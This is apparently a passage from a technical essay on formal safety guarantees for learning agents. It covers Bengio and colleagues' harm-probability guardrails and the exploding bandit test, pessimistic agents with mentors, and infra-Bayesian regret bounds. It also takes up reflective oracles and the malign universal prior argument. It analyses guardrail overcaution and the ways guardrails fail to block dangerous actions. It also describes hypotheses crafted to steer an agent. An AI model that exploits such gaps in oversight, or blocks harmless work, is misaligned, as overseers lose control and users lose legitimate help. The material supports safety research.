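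To obtain a guarantee, Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of plausible set as the cautious imitator, here made up of hypotheses about the environment. The number α again sets how much weight a hypothesis needs to belong to it. If

α < δ × the prior weight of the true hypothesis

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

the true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis in the plausible set

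As with the imitator, Ville's inequality guarantees that the true hypothesis stays in the set with at least this probability. When it does, the maximum over the set is at least the true value.

In the table, suppose the true hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.1 and δ is 5%. Then α must be below 0.005. The "dangerous" hypothesis, with a weight of 0.01, is in the plausible set, so the bound is 0.6 and the guardrail blocks the action. The paper also proves a weaker bound that doesn't require a plausible set. It divides the largest product in the table by δ times the prior weight of the truth. Here that gives 0.006/0.005 = 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

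If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, and all the hypotheses predict different distributions, the guardrail needs neither α nor δ. The true hypothesis eventually becomes the heaviest and remains so. From then on, the guardrail can use the hypothesis ρ with the largest product of weight and harm, because

w(μ) · harm(ρ) ≥ w(ρ) · harm(ρ) ≥ w(μ) · harm(μ)

and dividing by w(μ) shows that harm(ρ) is at least the true probability of harm. But the theorem gives no number of observations after which this is valid. Bengio and colleagues also regard the assumption of independent data as unrealistic.

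For dependent data, the guardrail has to be about as cautious as the pessimistic agent. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−20) and δ is 1%, α has to be below about 10^(−8). This limit depends on the weight of the true hypothesis itself, rather than the weight of a copy with an added punishment, because the guardrail's hypotheses already describe harm. However, the guardrail protects only against events that its hypotheses define as harmful, while the pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events of every kind.

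The guarantee also applies to one action at a time, and the remaining risks add up. Over T steps, the total probability of harm can be as high as δ + C·T. An agent that acts a million times with C = 0.001 has no useful guarantee, even if the plausible set always contains the true hypothesis. To add no more than 1% to δ over a million actions, C can be at most 10^(−8).

Taking the maximum has an advantage if someone can tamper with the data. Accurate records can't distinguish the true hypothesis, which is about actual harm, from its rival, which is about recorded harm, so an average over the two depends on their prior weights. With a small enough α, the plausible set probably contains both. If tampering is harmful under the true hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

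### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in the exploding bandit, which has ten arms and an unknown list of rewarding features. Each reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent favours arms that look more rewarding but still picks others at random. The explosion threshold is the best arm's expected average reward, so reward and safety conflict by design. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

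They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true list | Almost no explosions for small C, many for C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Average over current beliefs | No explosions for small C, many for larger C, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Dependent data | Maximum over the plausible set | Few explosions and little reward for α near 0, many explosions for α near 1 |
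| Independent data | Hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, much like the guardrail for dependent data with a low α |

The cheating guardrail fails at C = 0.1 because the risks accumulate. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93%.

For intermediate values of α, the guardrail for dependent data did about as well as simple averaging, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore does not show that taking the maximum gives a better compromise between safety and reward. The advantage of taking the maximum is the theorem, which requires a very small α.

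In this setting, the theorem requires α to be below δ/1,024, because there are 1,024 equally likely lists. Any such α puts all 1,024 lists in the plausible set at the start, so the guardrail must judge each arm as if all its features added to the reward. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. An arm with three features could have an average reward of 3 and would then explode with a probability of about 13%, so with C = 0.1 the guardrail blocks every arm with three or more features. Only about 5% of arms have fewer. In roughly 57% of episodes, the guardrail therefore blocks all ten arms immediately and the agent never acts.

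A larger α avoids this, but without the guarantee. In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random and no guardrail intervened. Even for large α, the maximum over the plausible set was at least the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, for arms with a true risk of 50% and a large α, the estimate was usually too low. The frequent overestimates came from the less dangerous arms. A guardrail whose estimates are usually high enough can therefore still fail to block dangerous actions.

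### Can a guardrail become too cautious?

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem of their approach. Their theorems limit how often the guardrail underestimates harm, but nothing limits how much it overestimates harm. A simple hypothesis that fits all the data may imply that a harmless action is dangerous.

For an agent that learns from its own actions, this error can be permanent. Suppose an action is fatal under a false hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, α is 0.005, and the hypothesis otherwise agrees with the truth. The guardrail blocks the action, so the agent never observes evidence against the false hypothesis, and it stays in the plausible set.

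Independent data don't always help either. If an action is harmless, the product of weight and harm is zero for the true hypothesis. The guardrail's estimate then comes from a false hypothesis under which harm is possible, however improbable that hypothesis has become. If the true risk is 0.001, a false hypothesis under which harm is certain can determine the estimate until its weight falls below a thousandth of the true hypothesis's weight.

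As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in the pessimistic agent. One demonstration can rule out a false hypothesis that the agent could never test on its own. This works only if the mentor knows which of the blocked actions are harmless.

How much caution we want also depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. In the bandit, a blocked agent only loses the remaining reward, but if a guardrail blocks a doctor's treatment, the patient may die. Similarly, *No Perfect Guardrail* argues that a language model guardrail that prevents every unsafe output can still create risk through the outputs it blocks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a program can block all forbidden outputs and allow all permitted ones only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For other policies, every guardrail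 allows some forbidden output, blocks some permitted one, or does both, even if the policy is precisely defined and nobody is uncertain about the world.

A very cautious guardrail can also have a low overall rate of harm only because it rarely permits action. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) studies a similar rule, which permits an intervention only if every retained causal hypothesis predicts a benefit. The paper bounds the probability that the agent acts and does harm, but notes that this does not bound the probability of harm given that the agent acts. Suppose the truth drops out of the retained set in 1% of cases, and the rule permits action only in those cases. The probability of acting and doing harm is then at most 1%, yet every action the agent takes could be harmful. The same caveat applies to δ in the guarantee of Bengio and colleagues.

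### A simpler pessimist

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives Cohen's earlier pessimistic agent a much simpler design, without the plausible set or worst-case planning. The new agent maximises ordinary expected reward under a universal prior, but considers rewards as low as −L possible, where L is a large number, although the rewards it actually receives lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose.

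Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step, and a new plan would bring 1 per step unless a hypothesis with weight p is true, in which case every later reward is −L. The new plan is better only if

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L > 0.9

With L = 1,000, p has to be below about 0.0001. If the worst possible reward were 0, any p below 0.1 would be enough.

A mentor takes over when the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower, which means that the agent sees no plan it can be confident in, and also during random trials. A trial starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own plans never bring about a simple, recognisable event before a mentor has done so. They describe this guarantee as tighter than the one from 2020, which also depended on the complexity of the environment. An event is simple if a short program can read the history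 as it unfolds and halt exactly when the event occurs. The future might plausibly change at a moment that such a program can pick out.

They also give a rate, which the 2020 paper lacked. If the true rewards are never negative, the agent's value falls noticeably short of the best mentor's at no more than about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, apart from a slightly larger exponent. (Mentors that the random trials hardly ever choose don't count.)

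The constants are a problem here too. For γ = 0.99, at step one million, a random trial starts with probability 1% and lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in control about 70% of the time. At step 10^12, the mentor is still in control about 4% of the time.

A larger L protects against less likely dangers but weakens the guarantee that the agent will be useful, much as a higher β or a lower α does. For a punishing hypothesis with weight 2^(−20) to push the value of a plan below −1, L must be about two million. With this L, the term 6(L + 1)²·T^(2/3) in the bound on the agent's squared shortfalls exceeds T until T reaches about 10^40.

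### A guardrail that relies on the average

The 2024 guardrail is part of a larger project, Scientist AI, which aims to build a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this system, which should keep several competing explanations of its data and favour the simpler ones that fit. A system that settles on one explanation too early can be wrong and overconfident, which increases the risk of harm.

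*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the safety argument for the system's central part, the Predictor. Given a question, the Predictor estimates the probability of an answer under the Bayesian posterior. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an output would raise the log-odds of harm compared with withholding it, and blocks the output if the increase is too large. For example, if harm has a probability of 0.1% without the output and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3.

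The theorem in this paper addresses a different danger from the one in 2024, that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate many related risks in a coordinated way. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

(the factor by which training can favour dangerous Predictors) × (the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error)

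where the share is measured before training begins. If only one Predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training can make such Predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share should be small because a Predictor is unlikely to start out with such a coordinated pattern of errors by chance. They expect the factor to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They don't measure either quantity, so these numbers are only an illustration.

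This guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true environment. In the table of three hypotheses, a perfectly honest Predictor would report a harm probability of 0.87%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action even if the dangerous hypothesis were true. The 2024 rule would have blocked it. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm caused by honest mistakes due to a lack of data. The new guardrail avoids searching for the worst plausible hypothesis, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for a large model, but it gives up the protection that search was meant to provide.

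## What if the hypotheses are wrong or misleading?

The pessimistic agent and the 2024 guardrail are safe only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. A real agent's hypotheses usually don't include it. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that the world is computationally far more complex than any agent inside it. An agent can still become very confident in one of its hypotheses when all of them are false.

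### A rotten bridge that rarely creaks

The robot at the footbridge considered two hypotheses. Under "sound" (weight 0.8), a tapped plank creaks with probability 0.2, and under "rotten" (weight 0.2), it creaks with probability 0.9. Suppose the bridge is rotten, but its planks are damp and creak on only half of the taps. Both hypotheses are then false because each gives the wrong rate of creaking, although "rotten" correctly predicts what happens to a robot that crosses.

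A creak multiplies the odds of "sound" against "rotten" by 0.2/0.9, and silence multiplies them by 0.8/0.1. One creak and one silence together multiply them by 16/9, or about 1.78. The odds start at 4 to 1. After 20 taps, half of which creak, they are about 1,260 to 1, so the robot crosses and falls into the river.

In general, when the data come from a fixed source, the posterior settles on the hypothesis whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. Here the divergence is 0.22 per tap for "sound" and 0.51 for "rotten". Only the creaks count, because the robot has no data about crossing until it crosses. If the planks creaked on more than about 58% of taps, the posterior would settle on "rotten" instead. At exactly the threshold, the robot would never settle, and would repeatedly become almost certain of one hypothesis and then the other.

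Worst-case planning does not help. If a mentor does the tapping, a pessimistic agent with β = 0.999 starts with both hypotheses in its plausible set but has dropped "rotten" by the end of those 20 taps. Ville's inequality limits how far the true hypothesis's weight is likely to fall, but it offers no protection here because the true hypothesis had zero prior weight.

The "sound" hypothesis predicts creaks on 20% of taps, and the robot hears them on 50%. This mismatch is a warning, but Bayes' rule only changes the weights of the hypotheses relative to one another, so the robot's beliefs don't reflect it. A designer could add a separate statistical test that raises an alarm when even the best hypothesis predicts badly. That test would have caught this error, but it cannot catch an error that concerns only the untried action.

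### Good learners with blind spots

An agent that does well under a broad range of hypotheses can still behave badly outside that range. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which the agent's hypothesis class contains only bandits, and one of its two actions is always worse than the other. A policy takes the bad action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good action once they don't. If the observations are coin tosses, the policy takes the bad action only about twice, so a patient agent with this policy has almost no regret. If the observations always alternate, like day and night, it takes the bad action forever.

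Adding a hypothesis that predicts the alternation fixes only this case. A larger class still omits some regular patterns, and a policy can act badly on any of them without noticeable regret within the class.

A Bayes-optimal policy is harder to fool, but it can also fail. In another example from *Performance guarantees*, the agent's actions don't affect its observations, but the agent considers it possible that they do. The observations spell out a Morse code message promising a long run of good observations if, until a certain step, the agent keeps taking an action that reduces its reward. The promise is false, and at that step a new message appears with an apology and a bigger promise. If the prior gives truthful messages much more weight than any other explanation of the Morse code, the agent keeps taking the action for a substantial part of its life. This happens even though the class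 is learnable and none of its hypotheses contains a trap, because the true environment is not in the class.

This example needs a contrived prior, and a universal prior may do better. *Performance guarantees* reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a sequence in which every even bit is 1 and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. No hypothesis in Solomonoff's class describes the whole sequence, but a normalised version of his predictor still learns to predict the even bits. Whether it also learns the right probabilities when the even bits are noisy is an open question. The case of an agent that acts is also open, since such an agent may choose actions because a hypothesis predicts large rewards for them.

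### Why an agent cannot easily model its equals

Even a very large class of hypotheses tends to leave out the agent itself and anything as complex as the agent. A program doesn't have enough memory to store a full model of a world that contains the program. The game of matching pennies illustrates another obstacle, which is logical. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ.

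Suppose the first player had a computable strategy that learned to predict every computable opponent. The second player could run the same strategy, work out what the first player was about to show, and show the opposite. This opponent is computable, so the first player's strategy fails against it. So any strategy that can learn to predict every computable opponent must be uncomputable. If both players use such strategies, neither player's hypotheses include the other's strategy.

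Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. A class of strategies has a grain of truth if it contains the Bayes-optimal strategies of players who believe that their opponents come from that class. Small examples are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One class with a grain of truth consists of strategies that cooperate until a fixed step, or indefinitely, but defect forever once either player defects. A player who expects one of these strategies can respond optimally with a strategy from the same class. It is harder to find a class that also contains every computable strategy.

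### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

The solution uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that Kim and Lee's model-free agent also relies on. As *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains, a program can ask the oracle whether any program, including itself, outputs "heads" with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

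That freedom to randomise removes the paradox. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it will output heads with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output tails after a yes and heads after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

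In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider the class of all environments that programs with access to such an oracle can simulate. They prove that a program with the same oracle can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for this class. To choose between two actions, it builds a second program that outputs heads with probability 1/2 plus half the difference between the actions' values, then queries the oracle on whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal. An environment in the class can therefore contain other Bayesian agents of equal power.

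In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) find that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply the missing construction and proof. If Bayesian players repeat a known game and have suitable priors over this class of strategies, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing each side about half the time. Thompson sampling also leads to approximate equilibrium when the players do not know the game, or even that other players exist. These strategies are limit computable if the reflective oracle they use is, and some reflective oracles are limit computable.

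Earlier theorems had suggested that results like this were impossible. One of them, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, adds small random numbers to the players' rewards. The two actions in matching pennies then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players do not randomise, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes adding arbitrary real numbers to the rewards, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the values exactly equal.

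Their solution assumes that all players consult the same oracle, and they find it hard to see what could justify that assumption for people. It also doesn't solve the problem of permanent harm. The result for unknown games relies on asymptotic optimality, so the theorem still holds for players who have ruined one another along the way.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by including the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, meaning the agent together with its surroundings, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Using reflective oracles, the paper constructs agents that start from a universal prior over such universes and still have a grain of truth.

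An embedded agent can learn about the world from its own choices, because those choices can have different probabilities in different universes. They therefore don't cancel out of Bayes' rule, as an ordinary Bayesian agent's choices do.

The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. Suppose both players earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.6q and defecting has one of 0.2q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above about 0.71. Classical game theory treats the two choices as independent and recommends defection whatever the copy does. The paper argues that a universal prior would naturally pick up similarity between agents, because a universe with two similar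 agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

The same reasoning can mislead an agent about danger. Suppose the robot at the footbridge believes that agents like itself cross 90% of sound bridges but only 30% of rotten ones. If it gives "sound" a weight of 0.8, then assuming that it crosses raises the probability that the bridge is sound to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. Crossing now looks better, although the robot has perceived nothing new. This inference is correct only if the robot's choices are actually connected with the state of the bridge. The paper proves that embedded agents converge to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response according to its own beliefs. They can therefore remain wrong about actions that none of them takes.

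### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, addresses false hypotheses more directly. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, and the true distribution may be any member of the set. The hypothesis therefore does not have to give a single probability for each percept. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members.

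Episode *14* of the podcast AXRP (2022), an interview with Kosoy, includes an example about a sequence of bits. A Bayesian who knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits might model them as fair coin tosses. If a third of them are actually ones, the truth is not absolutely continuous with respect to this prior, so the merging-of-opinions theorem does not apply. An infra-Bayesian can assign the odd-numbered bits a set of distributions that includes the true one, while still making definite predictions about the even-numbered bits.

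The same repair works for the footbridge example if "rotten" allows any rate of creaking from 0.4 to 1, and "sound" any rate from 0 to 0.3. The damp, rotten bridge then fits "rotten", and enough taps will show that it does not fit "sound". Wider sets are more likely to contain the truth but harder to tell apart. If both sets included 0.5, no number of taps would settle whether a bridge that creaks at that rate is rotten.

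The agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent takes the worst of several complete hypotheses, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis. *Performance guarantees* describes the infra-Bayesian worst case as a game against a malevolent opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and can do anything the hypothesis permits.

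This can protect the agent even against patterns that none of its hypotheses fully describes. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit at every step whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), which is about 61% of steps. It knows only the partial rule that no loss occurs at multiples of 4 or 9, so the worst Murphy could do to a sensible agent is cause losses at the other 67% of steps. Now suppose that when the agent sees the square-free pattern, it starts taking a pointless action that loses it another 0.5 per step. Murphy could then produce that pattern and cause an average loss of 1.11 per step, far more than 0.67. An agent with low regret under the partial rule therefore cannot behave this way.

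### What do the regret bounds cover?

Appel and Kosoy measure regret over T steps against the worst-case value of a true model, where a model counts as true if the environment never leaves the sets it allows:

regret = T × (the highest worst-case reward of any action) − the agent's expected total reward

Several models can be true at once. Suppose that under one model, arm A of a bandit has an average reward of at least 0.4 and arm B at least 0.5. An agent that always pulls B has no regret under this model, even if A's average reward is actually 0.9. But if the class also contains the true model that A's average reward is at least 0.8, an agent with low regret under every true model must get an average reward of nearly 0.8 per step.

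The agent forecasts with a kind of prediction market. Each model acts as a bettor, and a true model profits whenever the market's forecasts contradict it. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts must come to agree with every true model. For N models, the total error is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is 10.6 for 1,000 models and δ = 5%. This bound is close to the ordinary Bayesian one.

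Another bettor profits whenever the market's reward forecast is too high. Without this bettor, the market could keep forecasting 0.9 for an arm that pays 0.8. A model that implies only that the arm pays at least 0.7 would not rule out that forecast.

The agent then picks actions that should either give low regret or help to distinguish the models. For robust linear bandits, in which linear equations determine each set of distributions, the bound on regret after T rounds grows in proportion to √T and to the dimension of the hypothesis space. Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of that dimension. For learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most about H·√(S³·A·T), ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten steps, ten states, four actions and 100 million episodes, this bound is about 6% of the largest possible total.

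Appel and Kosoy have no efficient algorithm that reaches these bounds, and they leave open whether one exists for the episodic case. They chose the worst-case benchmark partly because comparing the agent with the best policy in hindsight can make regret grow exponentially with episode length. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) also describes competing with the worst-case value as the easier task.

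That easier benchmark can hide permanent damage. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that learns to predict objects but not people, whose behaviour may depend on how the robot has treated them before. Suppose these people make the robot's work worth 0.9 per step until it breaks a precious vase, and 0.4 per step forever afterwards. In this framework, a model allows the same set of outcomes at every step, so any true model must allow 0.4. If 0.4 is the best worst-case reward, a robot that breaks the vase on its first day has no regret.

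The episodic bound has a similar gap, because every episode restarts from the same initial state. Learnability results for infra-Bayesian environments with hidden states again assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, whatever Murphy does. *Performance guarantees*, whose author also has doubts about the theory, says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning has a good account of traps. An ordinary environment is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis whose sets each contain a single distribution, so the two-door example is still unlearnable.

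The post also describes an agent whose world turns out better than it expected. The agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and it expects the worst about everything else. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. If no hypothesis explains these events, Murphy would never choose to produce them, so low regret does not limit what the agent does next, and it may even touch the stove. A hypothesis that capped the average loss from unmodelled events might help, but the average has to be taken over some period. A fixed period fails if good and bad runs keep getting longer, while one that grows with the agent's patience can make the class unlearnable.

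### Hypotheses that mislead on purpose

The universal prior raises a different worry, which does not require the truth to be missing. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that some of its simplest hypotheses might contain intelligent beings who use their predictions to manipulate us. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument, which depends on several premises:

1. Very short programs can simulate rich universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules.
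2. In some of these universes, beings with goals appear and gain control over much of what happens.
3. Some of these beings work out that agents in other worlds base important decisions on the universal prior, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. A short rule can read a string of data out of their universe, and they can guess the rule well enough to control the string.
5. The resulting programs have enough prior weight to compete with an honest description of our agent's data.

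The beings would first reproduce our agent's observations correctly, so that their program kept its weight. Then, at a decision that mattered to them, they would change the program's predictions to steer the agent towards what they wanted.

The fifth premise depends on counting bits. An honest hypothesis must describe the laws of our universe and where in it to find the agent's data. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the laws take 300 bits and the location takes 200, for a total of 500. If the beings' universe also takes 300 bits, reading their output takes 50, and selecting one of about a million worthwhile targets takes 20, their program is 370 bits long and has 2¹³⁰ times the weight of the honest one. If the beings did have this advantage, no amount of data from before the decision would reduce it.

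The limit on a forecaster's mistakes holds no matter who causes them, but an agent facing one irreversible decision may not survive its first mistake.

### Could such beings steer the prior?

One objection to the bit count is that an honest program can use the same shortcut. It could simulate our universe and pick out an important decision there, without the extra bits needed to involve another civilisation. Whether the beings keep any advantage then depends on which description is shorter, and neither side can measure this.

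The fourth premise is also doubtful, because the beings cannot see which part of their universe the program reads. If they know nothing about it, their guesses should be no better than chance. Defenders answer that beings who planned carefully would do at least as well as chance, because they could always pick targets at random.

The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The universal prior is incomputable, so beings inside a program cannot compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. They would have to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions without being able to run it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That is true of computable problems, but it does not show that a useful shortcut exists for the universal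 prior.

Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical, gave the argument more credit in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's prior does not assume that the predictor is a computer inside the universe it predicts, although any real predictor is. Wyeth thinks this mistake may leave the predictor open to manipulation, but he still has many reservations. A commenter on the post expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalise it, and notes that a real system would use only an approximation of the prior, to which the argument may or may not apply.

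The argument about distant civilisations is best treated as an unproven possibility. But even if no such civilisations exist, a broad class of hypotheses contains some that turn harmful at a particular moment, as in the example of the imitator that makes an exception for snow.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy proposes to handle misleading hypotheses by having the agent delegate to an advisor. The beings inside such a hypothesis intend the harm, but for the agent the problem is not knowing which hypothesis is true. At the moment those beings have chosen to cause harm, the action that looks best under the misleading hypothesis is one that, under the true hypothesis, the advisor would never take. The agent therefore delegates, and the advisor's choice counts against the misleading hypothesis.

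This works only if the true hypothesis still has more weight than η, the agent's threshold for discarding hypotheses. If a misleading hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the truth, η has to be below about 0.001. In the invented example, where the advantage is 130 bits, η would have to be below about 10^(−39). Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations, which is proportional to 1/η, would then be too large to be useful. Delegation therefore protects the agent if misleading hypotheses have at most a moderate advantage over the truth, but nobody knows how large that advantage is in a universal prior.
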